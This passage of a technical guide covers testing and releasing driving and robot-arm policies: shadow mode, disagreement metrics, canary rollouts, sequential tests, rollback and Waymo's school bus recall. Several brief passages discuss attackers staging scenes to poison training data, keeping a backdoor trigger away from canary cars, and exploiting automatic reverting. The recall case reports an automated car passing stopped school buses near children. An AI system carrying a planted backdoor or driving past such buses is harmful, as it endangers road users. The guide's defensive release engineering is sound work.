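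That was a plan for validation, but later accounts of Tesla's practice are more about improving the software. In a letter to California's vehicle regulator covering the year to December 2017, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing in shadow mode and that it used the data to develop its technology. By 2021 it had built a training cycle around shadow mode. Engineers ran a model silently in customers' cars, looked at its predictions, adjusted the rules for saving clips, added similar examples to the training data and retrained the model. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the dataset for one Autopilot release went through this loop seven times and ended with a million ten-second videos. Tesla had 221 rules for saving clips, according to 42how, and not all of them depended on what the driver did.

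Other companies also use their fleets to find training data. Rivian's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that its customers' cars pick out "important and interesting events" for training. Motional, a driverless car developer, compares what its cars detected on the road with the output of a stronger offline labelling system, and trains on the objects the cars missed. GM does mention validation, and lists customers' cars, a development fleet and synthetic scenes as its three sources of data for it.

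Shadow mode needs different rules for validation than for choosing training data. Validation needs a rate that the team can compare between versions, so the candidate and the thresholds must stay fixed, and the team must know how many miles each count covers. When choosing training data, engineers can change the rules every day and save only the clips that look useful, but those clips are poor evidence of how often the policy goes wrong.

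An attacker can also stage disagreements between the two policies, like other unusual events, to get a scene selected for training. A release team should therefore keep clips from a validation run out of training until someone has checked where they came from.

### Measuring disagreement between two driving plans

A driving policy usually outputs a planned path, a list of positions for the next few seconds. The simplest comparison is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the two plans at matching moments:

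*ADE* = (1/*T*) × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*p*<sub>cand</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>dep</sub>(*t*)‖

Here *p*<sub>cand</sub>(*t*) and *p*<sub>dep</sub>(*t*) are the positions that the candidate and deployed policies plan for moment *t*, and *T* is the number of moments. The final displacement error is the distance between them at the last moment.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and both policies plan four seconds ahead in half-second steps. The deployed policy would keep its speed, and the candidate would brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Their plans end 16 metres apart, with an average gap of 6.4 metres. In another scene, the candidate would drift sideways towards a cyclist, and its plan ends 0.8 metres from the deployed policy's, with an average gap of 0.45 metres. The average gap is 14 times as large in the first scene, where the difference may not matter, but the drift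 in the second scene could kill the cyclist.

It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds for the distance between the two plans along the road and across it, with the tighter one across. The team should also log differences in decisions, such as one policy stopping where the other goes, even when the plans are close together.

Predictions are easier to check than plans. A forum post, *Sure about that?*, summarises a 2019 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, about a network that predicted when another car would cut in. The software waited about three seconds and checked whether the car had done so. The network ran silently and could not influence the other driver, so the driver's behaviour was a fair test of the prediction. A release team can directly score a policy's predictions about other road users if the policy outputs them, as Waymo's does. The team cannot check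 the candidate's own driving this way, because the car did not follow the candidate's plan.

### Measuring disagreement between chunks of arm movement

Many robot arm policies output a chunk, a short series of movements that the arm carries out before it asks for the next one. The equivalent measure is the mean difference over the steps and joints:

*D* = (1/*HJ*) × Σ<sub>*h*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*a*<sub>cand</sub>(*h*, *j*) − *a*<sub>dep</sub>(*h*, *j*)|

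*H* is the number of steps the arm carries out before replanning, *J* is the number of joints and *a* is the commanded position. Cowling (2026) used this measure in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* to compare policies with human demonstrations. Both versions must use the same *H*, because errors are larger for steps further in the future, and the same random numbers, if they use any.

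A plain average mostly reflects movements that don't matter. An arm carrying a bottle can take a high or a low route, and the difference between them swamps a few millimetres of error at the moment of grasping. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, dealt with this in three ways:

- An AI agent watched each recording and marked the short intervals that decide the outcome, such as grasping or inserting, and the researchers scored only those.
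- They smoothed the policy's output in the same way as the robot would in use.
- They used dynamic time warping, which lets each step match a slightly earlier or later one, so that closing the gripper a moment late does not count as a large error. A narrow limit on the shift stops the method from hiding real mistakes.

They then took the median over all the scored frames, which suits their purpose of ranking whole policies. A release team is looking for rare bad moments, which have little effect on a median, so it should also keep the largest disagreements.

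Two of the measures in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a study of a dexterous robot, can be computed from one policy alone. The first is how well successive action chunks agree where they overlap, and the second is how much the output changes when the robot's state changes slightly. A candidate that does worse than the deployed policy on either measure is worth examining more closely, even if its outputs stay close to the deployed policy's on average.

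### Setting thresholds and ranking by consequence

A team can set the disagreement threshold by making three comparisons on old logs. Comparing the deployed policy with itself, using different random draws, shows how much disagreement comes from randomness alone. Comparing the last two good releases shows how much a normal update causes. Comparing a good release with one the company had to withdraw shows whether the threshold would have caught a known fault.

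The team needs to know which disagreements are dangerous and which version was right, so the number of disagreements should not by itself decide whether the candidate passes. A candidate that fixes a fault has to disagree with the deployed policy wherever that fault appears, and two versions that share a mistake will agree when they make it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a score for ranking them, written for policies that manage communication networks:

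Δ = *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*<sub>cand</sub>) − *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*<sub>dep</sub>)

*Ĉ* is a model that predicts the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*. A positive Δ means that the candidate's choice looks riskier. For a robotaxi, the cost could be the predicted chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Braking on an empty road would then score close to zero, and drifting towards a cyclist would score high.

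The ranking depends on the accuracy of the cost model, which may share the policy's faults if both come from the same base network or field data. A second ranking by a hand-written measure, such as the time left before two paths meet, reduces this risk.

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, 2019) provides evidence that disagreements are worth having a person review. In an image classification test, a second network checked the first and a human settled their disagreements, which cut the error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%. Fridman also compared a second network with Tesla Autopilot's steering. The benefit depends on the two networks making different mistakes, and a retrained policy probably shares more mistakes with its predecessor than an unrelated network would.

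### What happens after the first divergence

If the candidate steered one degree too far to the right at 10 metres per second, the car would move 17 centimetres sideways in the first second and 87 centimetres in five, and would soon leave its lane. In shadow mode, as in a replay test, the deployed policy keeps the real car in position, so the candidate starts from the correct place each time and the log contains only a small, steady difference between the two policies.

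Shadow mode can also log an emergency that the candidate policy would not have caused. If the candidate would have slowed down earlier for a junction, the recorded car arrives faster than the candidate would have, and the candidate then commands hard braking. Only the first disagreement in a series is therefore easy to interpret.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this mismatch first among four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ. Another is that closed-loop results depend on the details of the controller and simulator.

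### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop results

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai trained three steering policies. One learned only from recorded human driving, and the other two practised in simulators built from recordings. The team measured the policies' errors on 1,500 recorded segments and then let them steer in a separate simulator.

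| Training | Error on recordings | Kept to the lane | Completed lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Simulator that redraws recorded images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulator using a world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the lowest error on recordings was by far the worst driver.

Better measures help tests on recordings predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving systems tested both on recordings and in closed-loop driving. It compared them using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relation. Across seven systems, displacement error had a correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which is too weak to tell from chance with so few systems. A composite score that checks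 the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress reached +0.90 across eight systems. But the system that scored best on the safety parts of the composite came third overall on recordings and fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

Cowling compared 82 saved versions of four types of policy using 930 attempts at a pick-and-place task on a real robot arm. Policy types with lower error on recordings tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This was partly because the types were scored over chunks of different lengths, but the larger cause was that some policies never moved the arm from its resting position. No recording contains that failure, because the human demonstrator always started. Shadow mode can miss it too, because the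 deployed policy starts the arm and the candidate then sees an arm already in motion. In the same way, it can miss a robotaxi policy that would never pull away from a green light. Scoring the first second of each task or departure separately should make such failures easier to see.

These comparisons mix very different policies, while a release team compares two versions of the same one, which ought to be easier. Waymo researchers, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that error on recordings and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as one type of model gets more data and computing power. But successive releases may differ by much less than that. Cowling trained four copies of one policy on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their errors on recordings differed by about 1%, but the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts.

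Huang and colleagues got the best results from recordings. Across 27 policies in simulation, their measure had a correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for plain error (−1 is ideal). When only the amount of training data varied, plain error ranked the policies almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, while their measure's correlation was −0.70. They do not present it as a replacement for trials on real robots. Shadow mode is likewise best used to find scenes that deserve a closer look, and an average disagreement score is not enough to approve a release.

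### Simulating onward from the point of divergence

A team can find out more about a disagreement by letting the candidate take over in simulation from that moment. Waymo developed a version of this for cases where a test driver took over and nobody knew what the car would have done. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the steps:

1. Give the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let the driving software continue.
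2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and simulate again.
4. If they still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the test driver took over and kept going. The car behind didn't brake in the recording, so the first simulation may show it hitting the back of the Waymo, although its driver would probably have braked.

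Waymo found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Over 6.1 million miles, its simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 real ones. Waymo notes that other compatible software versions can be run through the same events, which a release team needs to do to compare policies. The team should also simulate the deployed policy onward from the same point, so that simulator errors affect both versions.

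The method works for only a few seconds because other people's behaviour soon becomes guesswork, and Waymo calls the results informative but not definitive. Step 2 can also miss some harm. If a candidate edges into a junction and makes a cyclist swerve into traffic, the simulation shows no problem as long as the two recorded paths never overlap.

Another limit is that the simulator has to generate camera images once the simulated car leaves the recorded path. Goff and colleagues did this by shifting the recorded pixels, and found that this method typically works only within about four metres of the real position and does badly at night. In the braking example, the two cars are four metres apart after two seconds. A world model can go further, but in Goff and colleagues' tests it only partly reproduced a commanded sideways shift.

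### What is left for people to review

The example fleet drives 450,000 miles a day, so one disagreement every 10 miles gives 45,000 a day, or 15 per car. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 3,750 hours a day, or 625 people working six hours each, so the team has to reduce this workload.

The first step is to simulate what would have happened after each disagreement between the two policies. If disagreements led to contact as often as takeovers did in Waymo's simulations, fewer than 45 a day would do so, and people review all of those. They also review the 215 remaining clips with the highest risk scores and 100 chosen at random from the rest. That makes up to 360 clips a day, or 30 hours of work shared among five reviewers.

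The random clips show what the ranking misses. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 100 of them, the share of harmful clips could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which is more than 1,300 a day. After two weeks and 1,400 clean clips, that limit falls to about 0.2%, or roughly 100 a day.

A fault confined to one type of scene can still go unnoticed. Suppose the candidate handles stopped school buses badly and this adds 50 disagreements a day. The total rises by about 0.1%, and a random sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including even one of them. Grouping the clips by type of scene before sampling, as in the regression suite, makes the fault easy to see, because disagreements in the school bus group rise from the usual five a day to 55.

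Reviewers should judge which action was better without knowing which version chose it. Suppose they find a real difference in 30 of the random clips and prefer the deployed policy in 20 of those. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the team should review more clips before drawing a conclusion.

### Computing, upload and time

Running a second policy on the car takes spare computing power, and the candidate must never slow down the policy that is driving. The alternative is to replay recorded drives off the car. At an average of 15 miles per hour, the example fleet drives for 30,000 hours a day. Replaying all of it at normal speed would keep 1,250 processors busy around the clock, so a team without spare capacity in its cars will probably replay a sample.

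Replaying recorded work through a large arm policy can take longer than recording it did. Cowling needed most of an hour on one graphics processor to score the largest policy on about 11 minutes of recordings, using only every fifth frame. An arm operator can save time by running the candidate policy only when the arm requests a new chunk of actions.

Tesla's million clips came to 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes each. At that size, the example fleet would send 67.5 terabytes a day. Each car would upload 22.5 gigabytes, which takes half an hour at the depot over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Cars with lidar would send more. A company whose customers own the cars has no depot, and would have to rank disagreements on board and upload only the top few.

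Simulation adds a smaller cost. Running ten seconds of driving for each of the 45,000 daily disagreements comes to 125 hours a day, which would take about 26 machines if the simulator runs at a fifth of normal speed.

Shadow mode also delays the release. In two weeks the example fleet drives 6.3 million miles, enough to meet a once-in-a-million-miles scene about six times, though a backdoor shows up only if its trigger appears in that time. An operator that retrains every week must run two candidates at once to give each one two weeks, which takes more computing power.

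## Releasing to a small part of the fleet first

Shadow mode cannot show what happens when the candidate policy controls the car. To find out, the operator has to let the policy drive, and somebody must decide whether to allow this, in how many cars and where.

### Waymo's decision to release

Favarò and colleagues set out all twelve criteria of Waymo's release review:

| Criterion | What reviewers assess |
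|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the car, its driving and the service around it, including foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How likely an attack on the service is to succeed, and how much harm it would do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the software meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against the human model in conflicts that others start |
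| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, against human benchmarks and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules, per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
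| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly do |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the cars already in service |

Waymo weighs the results together, and no single criterion formally blocks a deployment, although single events have done so in the past. This leaves room for judgement, but it also means a good result in one area can outweigh a poor one in another.

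Waymo's twelve published criteria don't explicitly include poisoned training data. The cybersecurity criterion covers vulnerabilities in the service, and Waymo assigns it to the car's architecture (its sensors, computers and interfaces), not to its driving behaviour. An attacker who stages scenes in front of the cameras doesn't need such a vulnerability, and the damage shows up in the driving. Waymo's staff may still consider staged scenes under foreseeable misuse or in one of the reviews Waymo holds alongside the criteria. An operator who copies the list should add an explicit check for poisoned training data.

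At Waymo, each test method has an owner, who proposes targets, runs the method on the candidate release and writes a report. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation begins, so nobody can adjust them to fit a disappointing result. A separate team writes the safety case, the document that argues that the whole process is sound, because people tend to overlook flaws in methods they designed.

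The Safety Board also decides how the release will happen, and it can limit the risk in four ways:

- It can leave difficult conditions, such as dense fog, out of the release.
- It can set rollout windows, so that the new version reaches the fleet and each city in phases.
- It can cap the number of miles the fleet may drive.
- It can divide those miles between cities according to how well Waymo knows each one.

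If the tests can only rule out a serious fault that occurs more than once in 500,000 miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of occurrences of a fault they missed at 0.2 or below. Driving most of the early miles in the best-known city lowers the risk further, but the team learns little about the other cities. Waymo has not published how long its rollout windows last or how large its caps are.

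### Choosing the canary group and its control

Engineers named canary releases after the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run web services, explains the method. A robot fleet can use it too, but a failed web request costs the user a reload and a failed manoeuvre can injure someone, so the early stages should be smaller and the stopping rules stricter. The procedure has seven steps:

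1. List the cities, hours and types of scene that the trial must cover.
2. Sort cars into pairs with the same city, depot, vehicle type and working hours.
3. Pick one car from each pair at random for the canary group.
4. Run both groups on the deployed policy for a few days to check that their results match.
5. Write down the measures, the results that will stop the trial and the exposure each stage needs.
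6. Install the candidate policy in the canary group and compare the two groups at scheduled times.
7. Move to a larger group when a stage has reached its exposure without meeting a stopping rule.

The control group accounts for changes in traffic, weather and demand from week to week. Because of these changes, Google advises against comparing the same machines before and after an update. If an operator updated every car on the day the autumn rain began, hard braking would increase even if the new version drove as well as the old one.

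Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval for its driver-assistance system, has a related problem. It compares miles customers drove with the system on and miles they drove by hand. Tesla separates the results by road type but cannot control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. The two sets of miles may differ in all of these because customers choose when to switch the system on. A robotaxi operator can avoid this because it decides which cars get the new version, but it must also make sure that its ride-assignment software treats cars with and without the new version alike.

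The canary and control groups can still affect each other. If the canary cars request help from remote staff twice as often, the staff may take longer to answer every car, which makes the control cars perform worse too. Comparing the groups would then understate the harm. Google also recommends checking absolute limits, and a robotaxi team could set a limit on how long any car waits for an answer.

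The team also needs to separate its monitoring data by version. In Google's example, a new version handles 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests, which raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point. If the 30 canary cars, 1% of the example fleet, braked hard twice as often as the rest, the fleet's hard-braking total would rise by 1%, which would be easy to miss.

### Measures and stopping rules

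Google suggests comparing no more than about a dozen measures. With too many, the team gets frequent false alarms and starts to ignore them. The first stage should use the clearest signs of trouble, such as collisions, hard braking, broken traffic rules and stranded cars. The team can add less direct measures, such as trip times and passenger complaints, when the update goes to a larger group.

Some events should stop the trial the first time they happen, such as injuring a pedestrian or driving past a school bus that is letting children off. Hard braking also happens with the deployed policy, so the team needs to check whether it happens more often with the update.

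A small trial can detect only large increases in events such as hard braking. Suppose cars on the deployed policy brake hard once per 1,000 miles. In 14 days, 30 cars drive 63,000 miles, so they should brake hard about 63 times. With a control group of the same size, the increase must be at least about 56% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With ten control cars for each canary car, an increase of about 44% is enough. Adding control cars takes almost no extra work, because they already drive on the deployed policy. With 300 cars in each group, the trial can detect an increase of about 16%.

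These figures assume that the events are independent. In practice, one car with a badly adjusted brake or one awkward junction can produce dozens of events. The comparison in step 4 shows how much the groups differ for such reasons when both run the same version.

### Sequential testing

A team has to check the results every day, because waiting until day 14 could leave a bad version on the road for two weeks. But each extra check makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If engineers run an ordinary 5% significance test every day for 14 days and stop at the first significant result, they will stop more than 20% of candidates that are exactly as good as the deployed policy.

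A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One of the oldest, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score of how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Suppose a car normally gets stranded once per 10,000 miles, and the team wants to detect a doubling of that rate. After *x* strandings in *m* units of 10,000 miles, the score is:

*S* = *x* × ln 2 − *m*

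The score is the logarithm of the probability of seeing *x* strandings at the doubled rate, divided by the probability of seeing them at the normal rate. Each stranding adds 0.69 and each 10,000 miles subtracts 1. For a 5% chance of stopping a good candidate and an 80% chance of catching a doubled rate, the limits are:

- The team stops the trial if *S* reaches ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77.
- It concludes that the rate has not doubled if *S* falls to ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56.

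Each day, thirty cars drive 4,500 miles, which lowers the score by 0.45. If they have six strandings in the first three days, the score is 6 × 0.69 − 3 × 0.45 ≈ 2.8, and the team stops the trial. If they have none in four days, the score is −1.8, and the team can conclude that the stranding rate probably hasn't doubled. If the candidate is as good as the deployed policy, the trial takes about ten days on average. A single test on a fixed date with the same error rates would take nearly three weeks.

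This version assumes that the team knows the normal rate, so a storm could strand enough cars to stop a good candidate. Adding a control group of the same size removes the need to know that rate. The team then ignores mileage and records only which group each stranding came from. If the two policies are equally good, a stranding is equally likely to come from either group. If the candidate is twice as bad, two in three come from the canary group. Each canary stranding adds ln(4/3) = 0.29 to the score, and each control stranding subtracts ln(3/2) = 0.41, with the same limits as before. A storm now strands cars in both groups, so it affects the score much less. This test is slower, because the score cannot reach the upper limit until the canary group has had at least ten strandings, while the simpler test can stop after five.

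A sequential test should be able to end a trial early only when the candidate is doing badly. A low stranding rate doesn't show how the candidate handles rare scenes, so each stage should otherwise complete its planned mileage.

### How many miles rule out a fault

For rare and serious faults, the usual result of a canary stage is that nothing happened, and the team has to work out how much that is worth. If a fault occurs at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

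e<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a version has driven 63,000 miles with no fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as one per 21,000 miles. Tesla's submission reports that its engineering cars drove over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 793,000, or about one such collision per 264,000 miles. This bound applies to the system with a human supervising it, and the system alone could be worse.

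The same formula gives the chance that the canary group meets a particular scene. Thirty cars driving for 14 days would meet a scene that occurs once per 100,000 miles 0.63 times on average, so the chance of at least one encounter is 1 − e<sup>−0.63</sup>, or 47%.

| Cars on the new version for 14 days | Miles | Highest fault rate consistent with a clean run | Chance of meeting a once-per-100,000-mile scene | Chance of meeting a once-per-million-mile scene |
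|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63,000 | 1 per 21,000 miles | 47% | 6% |
| 300 | 630,000 | 1 per 210,000 miles | 99.8% | 47% |
| 3,000 (whole fleet) | 6.3 million | 1 per 2.1 million miles | almost 100% | 99.8% |

To rule out a fault rate above one per million miles, the team needs three million miles without a fault. That would take 300 cars 67 days, and the whole fleet about a week. A fault that rare will therefore usually go undetected in a canary stage of normal length.

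The figures in the table are optimistic for two reasons. First, they assume that scenes are spread evenly over the miles, but many occur in only one city, season or time of day. If all 300 cars drive in Phoenix, they have no chance of meeting a scene that occurs only in Atlanta. Second, and worse, an attacker who controls a backdoor's trigger can keep it away from the canary group.

The table also gives the chance of meeting a scene, but a faulty policy may handle that scene correctly most of the time. If the candidate fails in one encounter out of 20, the team needs 59 encounters for a 95% chance of at least one failure. For a scene that occurs once per 100,000 miles, that means 5.9 million miles, or 131 days with 300 cars. Somebody also has to notice the failure.

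### The Waymo school bus fault

Waymo's school bus fault passed the company's checks and reached the whole fleet. The company's recall report to NHTSA gives the cause. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The driverless release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

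The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a team that reran only the prediction software's tests could easily have missed it.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, about four weeks after the first cars had it. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring found the event, but engineers connected it with the fault only later. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. That incident reached the news, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo describes a car that slowed and NHTSA one that stopped, so these may be two separate events.

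In October Waymo's engineers saw that cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars got it eight weeks after the first known event. The recall Waymo filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

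The citation rate gives a rough idea of whether a canary stage could have caught the fault. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week that October, so twelve citations in 51 days come to about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, 30 cars driving for 14 days in the example fleet would have had a 5% chance of producing at least one citation, and 300 cars a 40% chance. The fault was more common than the citations, since the first known event did not lead to one, so a team reviewing recordings would have been more likely to find it than a team relying on citations.

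Waymo has not published the figures needed for a better estimate. The recall report omits how many cars ran the release between 20 August and mid-September, which cities they drove in, how many stopped school buses they met, how many times in total a car passed one, and which tests the release had passed. Schools were open for at least part of that period. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports violations in Austin from the first week of classes in August.

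### Encounters matter more than miles

Suppose cars in the example fleet meet a stopped school bus once per 2,000 miles during term time. In 14 days, 300 cars would meet about 315 of them. If the cars handled every encounter correctly, that would rule out a failure rate above roughly 1% per encounter. Thirty cars would meet about 32, and an equally clean record would rule out only a failure rate above about 9%. In July, 300 cars would still drive 630,000 miles but meet hardly any school buses, and a report that gave only the mileage would not show the difference.

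NHTSA rightly asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, letter of 3 December 2025). Waymo's own criterion for traffic rules allows success rates per encounter for behaviours it prioritises, but the company has not said whether these included behaviour around school buses in August 2025.

Where the cars drive also affects whether anyone notices a failure. Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district documented most of the cases that became public. The Los Angeles district, where Waymo also operates, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses. The cars may have behaved better in Los Angeles, or fewer people may have been recording.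 A release team should therefore search its own recordings for every encounter with a critical scene rather than rely on complaints.

Comparing the fleet with human drivers would not have revealed the problem quickly either, because Austin's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers.

### After the fix

The fix was itself an update, and Waymo installed it only after what the company called successful validation. Violations continued, and in a letter that November the school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but they are weak evidence about the fix because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

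In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Its transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed, and the total number of violations had reached 24 by mid-January. A four-hour test offers few encounters with buses. Even 80 encounters without a failure would have been consistent with a failure rate of nearly 4%.

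*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on a case with a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Testing the policy alone would not have revealed this failure, because the policy correctly requested a check. A canary trial runs the whole service, including the remote staff, so it can reveal this kind of failure if the team reviews the outcome of each encounter.

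Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the safety board had added another incident, on 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

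That finding does not show that the fix failed. Only about two months passed between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, while NHTSA may have counted incidents for up to a year afterwards. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the longer period even if the fix cut the failure rate sharply. To judge whether the fix worked, NHTSA needs the number of encounters before and after it. The agency has kept even the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody seeing and reporting the car.

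### Setting stage sizes and durations

A release team can use the same arithmetic to plan a trial by encounters:

1. List the scenes where a failure would be serious, such as stopped school buses, emergency vehicles and people in wheelchairs crossing the road.
2. Look up in the fleet's logs how often cars meet each one, by city and season.
3. Decide what failure rate per encounter the company can accept before it widens the release.
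4. Divide 3 by that rate to get the number of clean encounters needed.
5. Multiply by the miles per encounter to get the mileage.

If cars meet a school bus once every 2,000 miles and the acceptable failure rate is 1%, the team needs 300 encounters, or 600,000 miles. Three hundred cars drive that in just over 13 days, so a 14-day stage is enough. At an acceptable rate of 0.1%, the team needs six million miles, which would take the same cars more than four months. That is too long for a canary stage, so the team has to find the evidence elsewhere, for example by repeating the scene many times on a track or in simulation. It can also move canary cars onto routes near schools at opening and closing times, but the control cars then have to go there too to keep the comparison fair.

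For the example fleet, a reasonable plan would be to release to 30 cars for 14 days and then to 300 cars for another 14. The first stage would catch obvious faults. If the candidate had a serious fault that occurred once per 10,000 miles, this stage would have a 99.8% chance of revealing it, with about six events expected. Releasing to all 3,000 cars at once would produce about 45 events on the first day. The second stage covers rarer faults and supplies most of the encounters. If the fleet works in five cities, the first stage has only six cars in each, so a team mainly worried about local problems may want to start with more cars.

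The plan takes four weeks, which is a problem for an operator that retrains every week. Google strongly advises against overlapping canaries, because they can contaminate each other's results and staff can lose track of which version each machine is running. The operator could shorten the stages and accept weaker evidence, or train weekly and release only every fourth version. The slower schedule seems better for a policy that can hurt people, but each release then adds a month of new training data, which makes it harder to find the cause of a problem.

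Warehouse arms collect exposure much faster. If an arm makes 5,000 picks a day, ten arms make 700,000 in 14 days, and a run with no failures would rule out a fault that occurs more than once in about 233,000 picks. A drop in the ordinary success rate from 90% to 85% would show within hours. But an arm in a shoe warehouse never handles glass bottles, so the operator should choose canary sites by the goods they handle and count picks of each type separately.

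## Stopping a rollout and rolling back

A staged release limits the harm from a bad version only if somebody stops it in time. An emergency is a poor moment to design a stopping procedure, so the operator should agree on one before the first canary car gets the candidate policy:

1. A measurement reaches one of the written limits, or a person reports something the limits did not anticipate.
2. The monitoring software or the person on duty halts the rollout, so that no more machines receive the new version.
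3. The release server cancels the installs that are still pending.
4. Engineers save the logs and a record of the exact software version from the machines involved, because a reinstall may erase them.
5. The person in charge of the incident decides what to do with the machines already on the new version.
6. The team checks that every machine has carried out that decision.
7. Engineers look for the cause, and the people who approved the release decide whether it may resume.

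### What halts a rollout, and who decides

Some signals to stop a rollout come from comparing the canary and control groups. Others come from a rider's complaint, a police officer or a regulator's email, so the staff who answer those messages need to know how to reach the engineer on duty.

| Signal | What happens |
|---|---|
| One serious event, such as an injury | The rollout halts, and the canary cars stop taking rides until someone has reviewed the recording |
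| A sequential test reaches its limit | The software halts the rollout |
| Monitoring data stop arriving from several cars | The software halts the rollout, because missing data can look like good driving |
| Several people describe the same new behaviour | The engineer on duty halts the rollout |
| Someone finds signs of tampering in the training data | The security team halts the rollout and all retraining |

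When a rollout is halted, the rest of the fleet stays on the deployed policy and the operator loses only some time, so anyone on duty should be able to halt one without asking permission. Resuming should need the same approval as the original release.

A person should decide whether to revert, because reverting changes how machines already on the road behave. If the deployed policy has a backdoor that the candidate policy lacks, an attacker could also exploit automatic reverting by making the canary cars brake hard often enough to trigger a return to the deployed policy.

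### Cancelling pending installs

ISO 24089, the standard for vehicle software updates from the international standards body ISO (2023), separates receiving an update, installing it and activating it. An installed update is on the machine's storage but does not run until activation. When the operator halts a rollout, machines may be at any of these stages:

- If the machine has not received the update, the server withdraws it.
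- If the machine has received the update but not installed it, the machine deletes the file.
- If the machine has installed the update but not activated it, the operator blocks activation, or the machine may switch versions at its next restart.
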